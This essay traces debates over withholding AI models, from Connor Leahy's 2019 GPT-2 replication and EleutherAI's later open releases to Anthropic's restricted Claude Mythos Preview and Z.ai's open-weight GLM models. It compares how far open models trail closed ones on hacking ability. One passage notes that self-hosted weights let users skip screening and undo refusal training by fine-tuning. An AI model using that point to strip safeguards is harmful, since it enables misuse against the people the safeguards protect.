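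### A public deadline

Another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI before announcing a release date. He could have waited two or three days for an answer, warned OpenAI that he would go public, and waited a few more days. He could still have published his reasoning afterwards.

Pace doubted that this would have worked as well. OpenAI had failed to persuade Leahy when they did talk, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without the public announcement. A student could also reasonably expect no reply from a large organisation. The commenter answered that Leahy could not have known how things would turn out, or been nearly certain that OpenAI would ignore him.

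The commenter seems right that Leahy, given what he knew, should have emailed OpenAI first. It would have delayed him by a few days, and OpenAI's quick response suggests that he would have got an answer. But he published his essay more than three weeks before the planned release and asked for objections, so his announcement gave OpenAI most of the benefit of a private warning.

### Safety warnings as publicity

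The most serious objection is that Leahy deferred to OpenAI, which had built GPT-2, judged it dangerous and decided who could use it, and had gained attention from all three. In February 2019 VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the neural-network library Keras, had accused OpenAI of fear-mongering for publicity. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they were being cautious because they were not confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones.

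Calling a model dangerously capable also implies that its makers have built something impressive, so it is hard to separate safety from publicity here. The senior OpenAI employee's recollections support both interpretations. He said that staff had seen Google researchers mention long, realistic generated articles as an exciting prospect, and had wanted to "frame" the subject before others did. But he also said that staff had expected a terrible reception, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

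If researchers respected every safety concern, companies would be rewarded for exaggerating. Leahy wrote of "reasonable" concerns, so he did not mean that researchers should defer to every warning. But somebody has to decide which concerns are reasonable, and outsiders could not test the withheld model. Willison, whom The Decoder quotes, called such warnings "a great way to build buzz around a new model". He still thought one was justified in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described specific security flaws the model had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. OpenAI had published samples of GPT-2's writing, but these showed only that the model could write, and OpenAI's critics disagreed about how much harm would follow.

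The unilateralist's curse does not justify deferring to whoever is most worried, either. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something. If five actors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe release dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will object. Giving each of them a veto would replace too many releases with too few. Most of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose rely on the group's judgement, for example through a majority vote, and they warn that deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones. Leahy's rule avoids much of this problem if a concern only delays release for evaluation, as he proposed, and if someone other than the company that raised it can decide when the delay ends. In June 2019 no independent body existed to make that decision, and OpenAI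 controlled the timetable for GPT-2.

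## Release decisions afterwards, by Leahy and by others

In OpenAI's November 2019 report on the full release of GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues mention in a single sentence Leahy's decision to withhold his replication and the Brown students' decision to release theirs, without taking a side. They also thank Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen for comments on earlier drafts.

OpenAI thought other laboratories were becoming more careful too. It cited Hugging Face, which had decided not to release some of its internal language models, and AI21, which had based a public demonstration on a model of the same size as ones already available. This is weak evidence for the norm Leahy wanted. OpenAI chose the examples itself and didn't indicate that either company had held back because someone at another laboratory was worried.

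The report's recommendations suggest that there was little of a norm. OpenAI had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publishing, so it asked the field to develop frameworks for this, with help from other disciplines and the wider public. It wanted laboratories to share the work of analysing risks. It had negotiated each agreement with an outside partner separately, and suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms. It also asked for better communication between laboratories. OpenAI had talked to people who were copying GPT-2, but admitted it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", though Leahy had announced his plans in public. Before the February announcement, it had not known whether or how soon anyone else would publish a similar system.

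In June 2019, the month of Leahy's essays, OpenAI began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups. The project was still unpublished in November, but some members were already trying out processes based on it. Salesforce used one such process in deciding to publish CTRL, a large language model, along with an analysis of the social effects of such models. The Partnership did not publish its own recommendations until 2021.

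### EleutherAI and the copy of GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was much larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and gave approved users access over the internet. That July, Leahy and a few other volunteers founded EleutherAI, named after the Greek word for liberty, to build an open equivalent. In an anniversary post, the group traced its origins to a half-joking exchange on the chat service Discord (EleutherAI, 2021). Leahy still had free use of Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, and the volunteers wanted to see how far they could get with them, though they did not expect to get very far.

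In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply EleutherAI with processors, free of charge, for a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, produce a compressed version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. The group had already planned to publish them, but now it had promised to, before the model existed. Leahy had made no such promise to Google in 2019, so he had been free to change his mind about releasing his GPT-2 replication.

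EleutherAI released its first large models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. They had stayed on members' hard drives for months because the group saw them as practice runs and did not think anyone would care, not because of safety concerns. In June it released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest in size. A shortage of processors delayed the full-size copy of GPT-3.

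EleutherAI called the repeated safety concerns about the project reasonable and answered them in an essay, "Why Release a Large Language Model?". It first argued that some important safety research needs a model's weights, because researchers cannot study a model's internal workings through a paid interface, and some abilities worth studying appear only in larger models. Nothing terrible had happened since GPT-3 appeared, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It wanted to do the research before more dangerous models arrived.

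That reasoning concerns the danger of an AI system escaping control and barely covers spam or propaganda. The expected research did follow. Leahy later pointed to work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) that used GPT-J, and to experiments at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, that used the smaller models. OpenAI could have given such researchers private access instead, but its experience with GPT-2 suggests this would have been slow.

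EleutherAI's second argument was that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that a laboratory could get such a model largely by spending more money on a known design. EleutherAI listed six comparable projects, including three from East Asia, and cited OpenAI's estimate that it was six months ahead of replications at best. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of users to cause nearly all the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

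The percentages are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on the one about users. OpenAI concluded in 2019 that staged release mainly affected attackers with low or middling skills. Withholding weights achieves almost nothing if those people do little harm, but if they do a lot, for instance by sending large volumes of spam, a free model matters more than EleutherAI thought. And as in 2019, a company that could build such a model would not necessarily give it away.

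The third argument came almost directly from Leahy's first essay of 2019. EleutherAI argued that language models were only the latest tool for misleading people, and that hiding them would not fix the public's vulnerability. "Security through obscurity is not security," it wrote, comparing the models to Photoshop. OpenAI had used the same phrase about GPT-2. It conceded that obscurity would no longer work because motivated people could replicate the model from what was already public.

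EleutherAI did set a limit. It would not release a model with, for example, a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the essay does not say at what size between the two the danger would begin.

### Whether Leahy had changed his mind

In 2019 Leahy argued that researchers should respect a colleague's reasonable safety concern even if it might be mistaken. Two years later his group acknowledged that people had raised such concerns but went ahead with its release. Leahy had wanted to signal good-faith cooperation to OpenAI, but his group now thought the scare over language models resembled security theatre, because a large company loses little by putting its model behind a paid interface and calling that a contribution to safety.

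EleutherAI released its models in different circumstances, however. Leahy's rule was to allow time to evaluate a model, and about ten months passed between the GPT-3 paper and EleutherAI's first release. GPT-3 was nearly 30 times as large as GPT-J, and OpenAI was already letting customers use a model that performed about as well as GPT-J. In June 2019, by contrast, Leahy would have published what he believed was a full equivalent of a model that OpenAI was still withholding.

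Leahy has denied that EleutherAI ever stood for releasing everything. He said its policy was a judgement about one specific kind of model, and that he strongly disagreed with offshoots of the group that favoured openness in general. By his account, EleutherAI made at least two discoveries that could have made models more capable, and kept them private. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning step by step. EleutherAI later published that idea.

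So his views are more consistent than his decisions make them look. The EleutherAI essay leaves out the argument from precedent, which had outweighed his reasons for release in 2019, and covers only the effects of one release. It also relies on the likelihood that others will build the model anyway, reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe thought would lead everyone to publish everything. Someone who wanted laboratories to get used to waiting for each other could reasonably be disappointed.

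Some readers on LessWrong took a harsher view. One suspected that Leahy always found a good reason to do whatever raised his standing, first publishing large models and later starting a company. The commenter withdrew this after another reader objected to guessing at people's motives. A second commenter, relying less on such guesses, argued that people worried about AI should not act alone to develop or spread its capabilities, especially when they have a conflict of interest. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with Leahy now as the optimist. EleutherAI had discussed the risks at length, but mostly among volunteers who had joined to build the model.

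Leahy has conceded that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", though he does not think it was. He pointed to the research it made possible and argued that EleutherAI had also made AI safety respectable among ordinary machine-learning researchers. He said that four of the five core members who changed jobs because of the group went into alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

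At Conjecture, the alignment company he founded next, Leahy made secrecy the default, a policy he compared to wearing a seat belt. He expected to publish most of the company's work eventually, but research into how models function might reveal a simple way to make them several times more efficient, and nobody could take that back once it was published. He also wanted staff to be able to object to publication without risking their jobs or promotions, which fits his 2019 complaint about careers that depend on publishing first. The secrecy policy also fits the EleutherAI essay better than it may seem to, because if the GPT-3 paper did nearly all the damage, ideas need more protection than weights. In 2026 Leahy moved to ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

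### Restricted access in 2026

Few laboratories copied staged release. According to The Decoder, AI companies instead tested a model for dangerous abilities, added safeguards and then let people use it. Most leading American companies kept the weights private, so they could change the safeguards or cut off a user later.

Anthropic went further in April 2026 and withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found decades-old security flaws, from general release. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the decision to the "large increase in capabilities". It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* (2026), no major developer had judged a system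 too dangerous for the public since GPT-2.

Outsiders could check more of the case this time, though Anthropic still made the decision, as OpenAI had. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access and found that Mythos completed expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. But its tests had few of the defences that protect real systems. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He thought the model was "a big deal" but not the end of the world. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, said many of his colleagues saw it as more of the same. They disagreed about how dangerous Mythos was, whereas in 2019 people had doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous at all.

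On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. That was nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. By November the company was selling one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These schemes resemble the standing system for vetting users that OpenAI had suggested in 2019.

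### How much time withholding buys

A laboratory can restrict only its own model. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and followed it with GLM-5.3 in August. Several organisations have compared these with closed models:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested GLM-5.2 on general abilities and on hacking.
- In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks.
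- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI.
- At Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
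| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 overall; Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking | about 6 months overall; 4 on hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks; Opus 4.5 on long ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | the best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 5 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 do not quite agree. A gap of six or seven months would put it level with the best closed models from shortly before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues claim only that both models are strong at building complete attacks without human help, which could be true even if Mythos is better at it. AISI also found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. It had been between 6 and 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

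These figures are close to those for earlier models. The Brown students released their replication a little over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and OpenAI's upper estimate for GPT-3 was six months. The comparison is loose, because the students copied a published design, while Z.ai trained its own model, which reached similar scores. Still, a laboratory that withholds a model seems to gain roughly half a year before the public can download something comparable.

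A half-year delay may be more useful now than it was in 2019, because companies can patch software flaws but can't fix people's trust in what they read. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But finding flaws is easier than patching them, and in April 99 per cent of those the model had found were still unpatched.

It is harder to say whether the head start prevented a disaster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but he grew nervous after a run of critical software flaws in October. He largely stands by the claim, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, but he now thinks "fine" may understate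 the expense and disruption ahead. His evidence also came from an easier case than an April leak, because defenders had been working with Mythos for months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, which they could not have done before a leak in April.

### Whether rivals wait for each other

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 comes closest to what OpenAI did in 2019. The company gave selected security partners two weeks to evaluate the model before publishing the weights. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights,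 so anyone running the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. They can also try to undo the training by fine-tuning.

Z.ai did part of what Leahy asked for. It had commercial reasons to publish quickly, but it accepted that safety was a reason to wait and let outsiders look at the model first. However, its two-week delay was much shorter than GPT-2's nine months, and Z.ai set the length itself. It did not wait for Anthropic to decide that models like Mythos were safe to publish, and Anthropic has never published the weights of such a model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with such strong hacking skills, but Z.ai still published the weights.

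A company that builds its reputation on open weights gives up much more by waiting than Leahy did, and it may suspect that a competitor's safety concern is also commercial. The American laboratories' restraint is not clear evidence of a norm either, since they have good commercial reasons to withhold their weights anyway.

Governments may end up making some release decisions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted since early 2025 that China would turn to closed models, but open releases have continued. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more open source and, in the same speech, for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.
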